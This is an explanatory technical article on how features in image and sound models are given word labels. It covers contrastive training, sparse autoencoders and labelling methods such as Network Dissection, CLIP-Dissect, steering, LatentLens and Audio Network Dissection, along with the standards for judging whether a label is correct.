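# Describing what image and sound models represent in words, and what is lost

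## How pictures and sounds come to be compared with words

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or the movements of a robot arm. Each kind is called a *modality*. The model turns input from every modality into long lists of decimals, which look nothing like the original picture or sound, and does all its further work on those numbers.

Researchers usually describe what an image or sound model represents by attaching words to its parts. They look for a part that becomes active for certain pictures and call it "dog", "striped fabric" or "car crash". Other people then rely on those words to judge what the model has picked up from a photograph or recording. To find the words, researchers very often use another model, trained on pictures with captions or recordings with descriptions, that scores how well any picture or recording fits any phrase.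 How far a word can be trusted depends partly on how that model produces its score.

### Embeddings, neurons and features

A model turns an input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an *embedding*. The numbers work like coordinates in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training places inputs close together in this space when they are alike in ways that matter for the training task. No single coordinate has to mean anything by itself.

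A model has many layers of *neurons*, units that each output one number, between its input and the embedding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with interpreting these neurons one at a time: a single neuron can respond to several concepts, and a single concept can be spread over several neurons. If a neuron becomes active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, neither "cat" nor "car" is the right name for it.

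The usual explanation for why one neuron can have several meanings is *superposition*. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A model that gives each property its own almost-perpendicular direction can represent many more properties than it has neurons. The directions interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because any one picture has only a few of the properties. Each neuron contributes to many directions, so it has several meanings when examined alone. The word *feature* therefore covers either a neuron or a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to some property of the input.

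### What a sparse autoencoder does

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a vector $x$ of internal activity and rewrites it as a sum of a few features drawn from a long learned list. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, the two steps are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

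The matrices $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, most of them zero, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

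$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term penalises a poor copy, $S$ penalises activity in the feature list (here the sum of the absolute values of its entries), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

A vision model divides a photograph of a blue jay into patches and represents each one as a vector. For a patch on the wing, an SAE might produce a short list of active features, one of which responds to blue plumage. A researcher can set that feature to zero, rebuild the vector, add back whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, and run the rest of the model. If the predicted species changes, the prediction depended on the feature. Stevens and colleagues did this with features for bird markings, and the predicted species changed.

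An SAE's reconstruction of the original activity is never perfect. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that substituting one public SAE's reconstruction for the original lowers classification performance by 1 to 2 percent. SAE training also involves no words, so it produces a numbered list of features, such as feature 6,909 and feature 20,652, that somebody still has to name.

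### Contrastive training

The names often come through a *shared embedding space*, where pictures and phrases each have a position and a program can compare them directly. The standard way to make one is *contrastive training*, and the best-known result is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. They first tried training a model to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow because people write such varied things next to pictures. They then used the easier task of picking out the text in a batch that belongs to each picture. In a comparison of the two kinds of task, the easier one was about four times as efficient at producing a model that could recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled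 photographs.

One step of training starts with a batch of $N$ picture–caption pairs. For CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. An image encoder turns picture $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and a separate text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$ of the same length. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Comparing every picture or sound with every text in a batch of $N$ pairs gives an $N \times N$ table of scores. The $N$ scores on the diagonal are for true pairs, and the other $N^2 - N$, more than a billion in CLIP's case, are for mismatched ones.

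A function called the softmax then turns each picture's row of scores into probabilities. The probability that picture $i$ gives to its own caption is

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that controls how much a difference in score counts for. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is known as InfoNCE. In the form given by Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, it averages the negative logarithm of these probabilities over the batch and then does the same in the other direction:

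$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_i, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + L_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right).$$

The term $L_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}$ swaps the roles, using the probability that the encoders give each caption's own picture out of all $N$. Encoders that gave every candidate the same probability would have a loss of $\ln N$, about 10.4 for CLIP's batch. Encoders that always gave the right partner a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The program adjusts both encoders slightly to lower $L$ and draws the next batch.

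The loss depends only on how a true pair scores relative to the other pairs in its batch. Training therefore strongly encourages an encoder to keep whatever helps to tell one caption's picture from another's, and only weakly encourages it to keep what captions seldom mention. The task also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given picture. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call that assumption noisy and imperfect. A batch of 32,768 pictures may well include several of dogs on beaches, and each counts as a mismatch for the others' captions. Even after training, picture and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the space, a separation called the *modality gap*.

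### How a small difference becomes a confident word

After training, the model can classify pictures without further examples. A user writes a list of candidate words, the text encoder embeds each one, and the softmax runs over that list instead of the batch. Radford and colleagues found that putting the word in a sentence such as "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. One reason to add context is that a word alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone.

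Suppose a photograph of an animal scores 0.28 against "beaver", 0.25 against "seal" and 0.20 against "teapot". These numbers are invented, but the temperature to use with them is not. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and, as Mager and colleagues note, settles at 0.01, which is as low as Radford and colleagues allowed it to go. Dividing the scores by 0.01 gives 28, 25 and 20. Relative to the first, the exponentials are 1, $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$, and dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row here:

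| Temperature | "beaver" (0.28) | "seal" (0.25) | "teapot" (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| 0.07 | 50.8% | 33.1% | 16.2% |
| 0.01 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |

So a lead of 0.03 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 comes out as near certainty.

Now suppose the animal is an otter, but "otter" is not on the list. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so "beaver" still gets 95%, but that figure assumes that one of the listed words is correct. If someone adds "otter" and it scores 0.31, "beaver" falls below 5%, although its own score has not changed. The percentages also don't show how good the best match is. Scores of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.00 would give the same bottom row, because only the differences between scores matter.

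### The standard models, and who still uses them

SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in March 2023, changes the loss to treat each picture–caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, instead of comparing all the captions in a batch against each other. A sigmoid function turns each pair's score into a probability. Every word on a list can therefore have a low probability, which in principle allows the answer "none of these". But according to *BiCLIP* (2026), people who classify pictures with SigLIP typically run a softmax over the candidate words, which forces a choice among them again. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which is multilingual and outperforms the original at every model size.

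*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) applied the CLIP recipe to sound, using 128,010 pairs of a recording and a text description. Given only the class names, the model sorted the recordings of ESC50, a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, with 82.6% accuracy, slightly above the human figure of 81%. On one test of emotion in speech, its accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers suspect this is because the captions mostly name sound events and settings and do not describe what people say or how they say it, which fits how the loss works.

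In *LAION-Audio-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) trained the CLAP2 models with the same objective as CLIP, using 365 million pairs of sounds and captions from a pool of 500 million recordings. Other AI models had written the captions for 94% of the pool. When CLAP2 matches a sound with a phrase, it is therefore mostly matching the sound with the way a captioning model would have described it.

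Encoders of this kind are also built into larger systems. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design for multimodal language models as a pretrained encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP for images, attached to a pretrained language model. Google's Gemma 3 uses a frozen SigLIP encoder (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). Variants of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places in a ranking of vision encoders for such models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Physical AI* (2026), models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements usually use SigLIP or DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions. The robot model π0.5 uses a SigLIP encoder (*FoveaVLA*, 2026).

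Some recent models don't use a pretrained encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that feeds patches of pixels and slices of sound almost directly into the language model, and Thinking Machines' Inkling works in a similar way. Kimi K3 keeps an image encoder but trains it from scratch together with the rest of the model. This may well become more common. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared the options using the same total amount of computation and found that an encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Even then, CLIP and its relatives would still be useful for labelling, because a researcher can score pictures against words in CLIP while studying a different model.

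### Input, representation and label

It is easy to confuse what an input contains, what a model represents of it, and the words someone has attached to that representation.

A model may not take in all the information an image contains, such as the total on a scanned invoice. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small language models on the same kinds of images, some with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and some with raw pixel patches. They then tested how well the models predicted the digits in answers about documents, once with the real image and once with a plain grey one. The real image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% in models with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points in models without it. When the researchers shuffled the patches of each image, the two kinds of model did about equally well on five of the six image types tested, which suggests that the encoder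 mainly added information about the arrangement of the picture, including the order of characters on a page. The test measures only the information a model uses, and a model could also hold information it doesn't use. The result also doesn't hold for all encoder-free models, since Ge and colleagues found that the much larger Gemma 4 12B does use the arrangement of document images.

A label can be wrong even when the representation is good. In the otter example, the embedding was labeled "beaver" because the list of candidate words did not include "otter". Once "otter" was added, the embedding scored higher against it than against any other word.

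A label can also fit every picture a researcher has looked at and still be wrong about the feature. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responds to the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. They then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a feature that was active on the same Brazilian pictures. The ImageNet photographs that activated this second feature most strongly were of lamps, although "Brazil" would have been a natural name for it based on the Brazilian pictures alone.

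## How a feature is given a label

People named the "Brazil" feature by looking at pictures. Stevens and colleagues chose patches of an image, found the SAE features most active there, collected the photographs that activated each feature most strongly and wrote down what the photographs had in common. This is manageable for a few dozen features, but their SAE had 24,576, and they list the need for manual exploration as a remaining problem. Most labelling procedures automate part of this work.

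Labeling methods start from a feature and look for words that describe it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes this from the reverse task, which starts with a word such as "horse" and looks for the features that go with it. The reverse task is useful for removing a known concept from an image generator, but less useful for finding out what a model has learned, because it finds only what someone thought to search for.

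### The first automatic labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled neurons by comparing where they were active with where known things appeared in a picture. They merged several existing collections of annotated pictures into one called Broden. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, and most of the labels apply to individual pixels. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs one number for each position in the picture, which gives a coarse map of where it is active. The inputs are the network and Broden, and the steps for each neuron are:

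1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the recorded values exceed. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the places above the threshold.
3. For each concept $c$, compare the marked places $M$ with the region $L_c$ labelled $c$, adding up over the pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

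4. Output the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A threshold of 0.04 is low, because two regions of the same size reach it when just under 8% of each overlaps the other.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label described most of the image patches that strongly activated its neuron. For the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, the raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. The labels did worse in the first layer, at 37% compared with 82%, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what many of those neurons responded to. Both comparisons leave out neurons that people could not interpret. A neuron that responds to a concept missing from Broden gets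 a low score, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

It also assumes that single neurons are worth naming, which the researchers tested by randomly rotating the space of a layer's 256 neurons, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. In that network, at least, the original neurons matched nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures did.

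Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free description. Their procedure, MILAN, depends on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons from seven models. The researchers trained two models on these. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe a set of image regions $E$ with the words $d$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. To label a new neuron, MILAN then needs only the network and a set of pictures:

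1. Take the 15 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly and mark the active regions in them.
2. Use the first model to write candidate descriptions of what the regions have in common, and keep the 50 most probable.
3. Score each candidate by $\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$.
4. Output the candidate with the highest score.

The second term in the score penalizes stock phrases. One of the neurons in the study is active on grass near animals, but not on grass alone. As an invented example, suppose the first model gives "green grass" a probability of 0.020 and "grass near animals" 0.015, while the second model gives them 0.01 and 0.0001. The scores are then −2.99 and −2.36, so the more specific description ranks higher even though the first model gave it a lower probability.

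On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer to people's than Network Dissection's labels were. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Some of MILAN's descriptions were vague, such as "similar color patterns", and it described one set of brass instruments as noodle dishes. MILAN works best when a new neuron responds to the kind of thing annotators had already described.

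### Words from a shared embedding space

With CLIP, researchers could label features without having people annotate anything for the purpose. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses unlabelled pictures, a separate list of words (usually the 20,000 most common in English), CLIP itself, and the network under study, which can be a different kind of model from CLIP.

1. Embed the pictures and words with CLIP and score every picture against every word. Each word now has a profile, which is its list of scores across the pictures.
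2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each one. This is the neuron's profile.
3. Compare the neuron's profile with the profile of each word.
4. Output the word with the closest match.

The obvious way to compare two profiles is by cosine similarity, but it performs poorly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the neuron. A better rule uses only the set $B$ of pictures that activate the neuron most strongly:

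$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x \in B} \log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the softmax probability that CLIP gives to word $t$ for picture $x$, and $p(t)$ is how well $t$ fits the top pictures of the layer's neurons on average. The formula has the same form as MILAN's, but uses CLIP's scores in place of the two trained models. The version that worked best gives each picture a probability of belonging to $B$, with 0.998 for the top picture and 0.97 for the hundredth, and ignores lower-ranked pictures.

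To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. The procedure chose from the 1,000 class names and picked the right one for 95% of the neurons. For 500 neurons chosen at random, the descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time. The procedure labeled five layers of a standard network in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN.

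The procedure can find the right label even when none of the pictures it uses would convince a person. With a set of pictures that contained no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the neuron's responses to those pictures rose and fell with CLIP's scores for the bird's name.

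CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP handling the subject of the images well, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may not work on, for example, a network that classifies astronomical images. It also relies on one word being enough to describe a neuron. Because it averages each neuron's activation over the picture, it ignores where in the picture the neuron was active.

SpLiCE describes a whole CLIP embedding instead of a neuron. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, treat a picture's embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. The inputs are a picture, CLIP and a fixed vocabulary:

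1. Embed the picture as a vector $a$, and put the embeddings of the vocabulary's words side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$.
2. Find the list of amounts $c$, one per word, that minimises

$$\|a - Dc\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1.$$

3. Output the words whose amounts are not zero.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) states SpLiCE's problem as an objective with two terms. As in SAE training, the first term penalises error in reconstructing the embedding, and the second keeps the list of concepts short. A photograph of a dog on a beach might be described as 0.4 of "dog", 0.3 of "beach" and 0.1 of "ball". SpLiCE's directions have names from the start, whereas an SAE learns directions that must then be named. Whatever SpLiCE's vocabulary cannot express becomes part of the error. The method also assumes that a sum of text embeddings can come close to an image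 embedding, which the modality gap makes doubtful.

In January 2026 Qin and colleagues changed the model itself to make naming easier. Their Sparse CLIP ends with a ReLU and has an embedding of 55,296 entries, compared with 768 in the ordinary version. Each entry serves as a feature, and in the version they studied most closely, fewer than 0.5% of the entries are active for a typical input. On six image-classification tests, this version and an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison both averaged 75.1%, but the sparse model was worse at finding the right caption for a picture (57.0% against 62.7%).

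Pictures and text activate the same entries, so a feature can get its name directly from the text encoder:

1. Build a vocabulary from the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and the 20,000 common words from CLIP-Dissect. This comes to 98,619 words.
2. Run each word through the text encoder and record how strongly it activates the feature.
3. Output the word with the highest activation.

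Qin and colleagues then compared each feature's strongest words with its strongest pictures out of 80,000. They report a close match for most features but give no figure. The pictures for their "dog" feature include photographs, abstract logos and written text. Another feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but its strongest words are mostly names of cities. "British" is a sensible summary of the two lists, but a method that automatically used the top word as the label could choose the name of a city instead.

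A feature's name can also change during training. One went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", so a label for an early version of a model may be wrong for the finished one. Naming by the strongest word works only for shared features, which both text and pictures activate. For a feature that only pictures activate, the strongest word means little. Qin and colleagues point to earlier work in which most SAE features from an ordinary CLIP were activated by only text or only pictures. The method also can't name the features of CLIP models already in use, because it needs a model trained in this way.

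### Sentences from a multimodal language model

A common current method for labelling SAE features in other vision models is to show a multimodal language model the pictures that activate a feature most and ask for a caption. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* describes a standard version, which requires a vision model with a trained SAE, a large set of pictures and the language model that writes the label.

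1. Run the pictures through the vision model and the SAE, and average the feature's activation over the patches of each picture.
2. Take the five pictures with the highest averages.
3. Either cover the patches where the feature is inactive or lay a green heat map over those where it is active.
4. Instruct the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence, and use that sentence as the label.

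The language model can now write any label, and it chooses one based on how it interprets five pictures, without a scoring rule. The procedure assumes that what the pictures share is also what activates the feature. If a feature for branches is most active in photographs of perched birds, the model may well label it as a feature for birds.

The same researchers, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, proposed a different method in March 2026. In a multimodal language model the vision encoder passes its output on to the language model, so they could activate a feature artificially and have the language model describe the result. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To label feature $i$, whose direction is $w_i$, they used these steps:

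1. Give the model a plain white image.
2. At the layer where the SAE was trained, change the vector $h_j$ of every patch $j$ to $h_j + \alpha w_i$. The strength $\alpha$ is a number chosen beforehand using 500 features.
3. Run the rest of the model with an instruction to describe the highlighted element, starting with "The highlighted element in the image is a".
4. Use the completed sentence as the label.

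This is known as *steering*. It needs no pictures at the labelling stage, and the label for a branch feature cannot mistakenly include a bird from the background, because there is no background. It assumes that the language model can interpret internal activity that no real picture produced. The answer must also depend on the feature, but language models can describe things that aren't there. When the researchers showed Gemma 3 the white image without activating any feature, the two smaller versions described a blank white space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight.

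They checked for this by steering with random directions and by asking an image generator to draw pictures from each label. Their score is the chance that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so useless labels should score about 50%. Random directions scored 44 to 45%, which suggests that the real labels do come from the features. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder were:

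| Labelling method | Inactive patches covered | Heat map on active patches |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning the top five pictures | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| Captioning them while steering | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Steering on a white image | 67.5% (no pictures) | 67.5% (no pictures) |

Steering alone is the weakest of the three methods, but adding it to the captioning method improves the labels. Labels from steering alone also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, so a stronger language model may produce better labels for the same features without any change to the vision encoder.

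### Labels for a single patch

Someone may also want to know what a model represents about one part of a picture. In most multimodal language models, each patch of the picture becomes a vector, called a *visual token*, that the language model processes alongside the vectors for words. Older methods compare this vector with the model's vocabulary. EmbeddingLens uses the vectors that stand for words as they enter the model, and LogitLens uses the vectors that the model uses to predict the next word.

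Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that a better comparison is with words that the model has already processed as part of a sentence. By then the vector for "stories" in a sentence about a tall building differs from the vector for "stories" in one about books. Their method, from February 2026, takes a multimodal language model, a picture and a collection of sentences:

1. Run about 3 million short picture captions through the language model and store the vectors of their words at eight different layers, with up to 20 examples of each vocabulary item.
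2. Run the picture through the model and take the vector of the chosen visual token at any layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector, including those from other layers.
4. Output the five closest words, each with the sentence it came from.

For a patch showing part of a clock tower, one of the closest words was "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the words fitted the patches. Averaged over 15 models and the layers they tested, 68% of visual tokens had a fitting word with LatentLens, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for LogitLens. One fitting word out of five was enough, and it could refer to something elsewhere in the picture or to a related idea. This standard was generous, but it was the same for all three methods, and GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases.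 The LatentLens figure also varied a lot between models, from 86% for one with 7 billion parameters to 33–35% for two larger ones.

The collection of captions can be much smaller. Using 1% of the stored word vectors lowered the share of tokens with a fitting word only from 72% to 67% in the three models tested, but the descriptions became less precise. LatentLens assumes a patch and a word have similar content if their vectors point in similar directions. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the model's answers depend on the content these words describe.

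### Why sound is harder to label

Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, adapted these ideas to models that process sound. The name stands for Audio Network Dissection. The inputs are a sound model, a set of recordings, a list of possible concepts, a second model that writes captions for recordings and a language model. The procedure gives three kinds of label for each neuron:

1. Caption every recording, and record how strongly it activates the neuron.
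2. Score each concept on the list against every caption, using CLIP's text encoder. Output the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations.
3. Have the language model summarise what the captions of the most activating recordings have in common, and do the same for the least activating ones. Remove any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second, and output what remains.
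4. Pick out the words in this summary that describe sound, and output them as a set.

The second step applies CLIP-Dissect, using captions in place of the recordings. Captions gave the right class for 100%, 76% and 58% of the final-layer neurons in three models, compared with 96%, 74% and 46% when Wu and colleagues compared sounds with words directly through CLAP. Wu and colleagues then rated labels for 120 hidden-layer neurons from 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 3.49, the concepts chosen through captions 3.24 and those chosen through CLAP 2.73.

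They did this rating themselves because they were dissatisfied with the descriptions from paid online workers. Their explanation is that people find it very hard to say precisely what a group of recordings has in common. They also note that sound datasets are smaller and that models for detecting sound events recognise a narrow range of classes, so there is less to build labels from.

Features in sound models are hard to label partly because of the nature of sound. An object in a picture usually has an outline, so a researcher can isolate it by covering everything else. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note, runs through the whole sound and can't be cut out. The words for it, such as "bright" or "warm", are often borrowed from other senses, and two listeners may use them differently. Rhythm is a relation between events at different times, so a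 heat map along a recording could show when a feature was active, but not whether it was responding to a drum or to the spacing of the drumbeats. Duration is hard to describe because "long" depends on the source. A long bird call, for example, would be a very short siren. Short clips also can't show whether a feature responds to sounds that last for minutes.

Captions make this worse because they tend to name the source of a sound and leave out its qualities, as do the captions used to train CLAP. If the caption for a recording is "a dog barks", the later steps of AND cannot recover how rough or regular the barking was.

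The qualities that AND's descriptions do include are basic, and Wu and colleagues list "high-pitched", "high-quality", "clear" and "loud" as common ones. The model still seems to depend on such qualities. When the researchers removed the 10% of neurons whose descriptions had the most basic adjectives, accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points more than when they removed the 10% with the most other adjectives, such as "dramatic" or "repetitive".

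### One feature, several labels

In the steering study, three methods gave the same feature different labels. Captioning the pictures that activated it most strongly produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Activating the feature on a white image produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries." Combining the two methods produced "Flowering tree branch."

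The labels all mention a branch, and the researchers treat the bird as a mistake caused by the context. ImageNet has 59 classes of bird, and many of those photographs will show branches, so a feature for branches could easily have birds in its top five pictures. The researchers looked at the 300 features for which captioning and steering differed most on another measure of quality. With heat maps, captioning named an animal for 125 features that steering had described as background. Covering the inactive patches reduced this number to 23, but in Gemma 3 it also gave worse labels overall. Covering patches may remove a distracting bird, but in other pictures it could remove the surroundings that make a small patch recognisable.

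The steering label may also be wrong in some details. Neither of the other labels mentions dark berries, and a language model that can describe a bird in an empty white image could also have made up the berries.

Labels can also differ without any of them being wrong. For one neuron in a network trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect returned "chevrolet", Network Dissection "car" and MILAN "vehicles". For another, Network Dissection returned "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". The same pictures could support both labels, since "crosswalk" names a thing and "horizontal lines" describes how it looks.

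In other cases the methods give different labels because they measure different things. Krojer and colleagues gave a model a picture of printed text. For the patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and LogitLens returned "potato". LogitLens uses the vectors that the model uses to predict its next word, and "potato" can reasonably follow "couch".

### What the procedures have in common

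Each procedure needs a source of words, something to activate the feature and a way to decide which words fit.

| Procedure | Source of words | Probing set | Measure of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's list of concepts | Broden's pictures | Overlap of regions |
| MILAN | Model trained on people's descriptions | Pictures; the top 15 count | Probability of the description, adjusted for stock phrases |
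| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | Any pictures | Match between activations and CLIP scores |
| SpLiCE | Fixed vocabulary | The picture being described | Error in rebuilding the embedding, plus a penalty for using more words |
| Sparse CLIP | 98,619 words | The same words | Highest activation |
| Captioning top pictures | Multimodal language model | Pictures; the top five count | The language model's judgement |
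| Steering | Multimodal language model | None; a white image and the feature's direction | The language model's judgement |
| LatentLens | Words in 3 million captions | The patch being described | Cosine similarity |
| AND | Concept list or language model | Captioned recordings | Match with the captions, or the language model's judgement |

A change to any one of these can change the label even if the feature stays the same. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the same final-layer neurons many times with different settings. With ImageNet pictures, the 1,000 class names and their best rule, 95.0% of the labels were correct. Replacing the pictures with the set that had no dogs or birds lowered this to 46.2%. Keeping the ImageNet pictures but comparing profiles by cosine similarity lowered it to 15.9%.

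Another measure of the vocabulary's effect is how similar each label was in meaning to the true class name, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.97 when the class names were on the list and 0.53 when the list was the 20,000 common words. Many of the exact names were probably missing from the longer list, so the best available word was often only a rough fit.

Steering removes the need to choose a probing set for each label, but the images used to train the SAEs still influence the result. The researchers trained theirs on ImageNet and suggest this is why the features they found mostly represent things common in that dataset, such as animals, people and natural scenes.

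## What makes a label correct

Each labelling method outputs the words that score best on its own measure of fit. In the steering study, three methods each gave a different label to the same feature for branches. Choosing between such labels requires a test that doesn't depend on the methods that produced them, and a decision about what that test should measure.

### Four standards

Suppose someone has named a feature "dog". There are at least four ways in which the name could be right:

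1. *Coverage*: the feature is active when a dog is present.
2. *Specificity*: the feature is inactive when there is no dog.
3. *Role*: the rest of the model uses the feature as information about dogs, for example to write "dog" in a caption.
4. *Prediction*: a person who knows only the name can tell how the feature will behave on new pictures.

A label can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A feature that is active for every furry animal covers all dogs but is not specific to them. Another feature might be active only for dogs but unused by the rest of the model, so deleting it would change no output. A third might pass every check on ordinary photographs because it depends on the texture of fur. The label "dog" would then wrongly predict that the feature is active for a line drawing of a dog.

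Specificity is easy to overestimate when the named thing is rare. As an invented example, take 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a dog. The feature is active on 90 of those and on 5% of the rest, which is 495 pictures. It is correctly inactive on 95% of the pictures without a dog, which sounds good, but only 90 of the 585 pictures that activate it contain one. Researchers call this share (15%) the *precision* and the share of dog pictures that activate the feature (90%) the *recall*. A common way to combine them is

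$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which gives 0.26 here. Someone who looked only at the strongest pictures might see nothing but dogs.

### Activity and role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part $U$ of a model to represent a learned concept $C$. $U$ must be active on instances of $C$, and removing or manipulating $U$ must take away or change the role of $C$ in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. A unit that is always active would meet a literal reading of the first condition for every concept, so specificity needs to be a separate standard.

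Freiesleben finds the evidence from Network Dissection weak on both conditions. Even the best example units overlapped their concept's region by only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". A later study by some of the same researchers removed units and found that accuracy on a class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes these small effects as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts.

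That conclusion may be too strong. If 37 units carry information about airplanes, removing one could have little effect because the other 36 remain. Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would also do little damage. If removing the whole group destroyed the network's ability to recognise airplanes, "airplane" would be a good name for the group but a doubtful one for any single unit. Removing features can also have a clear effect. When Stevens and colleagues set features for bird markings to zero, the predicted species changed.

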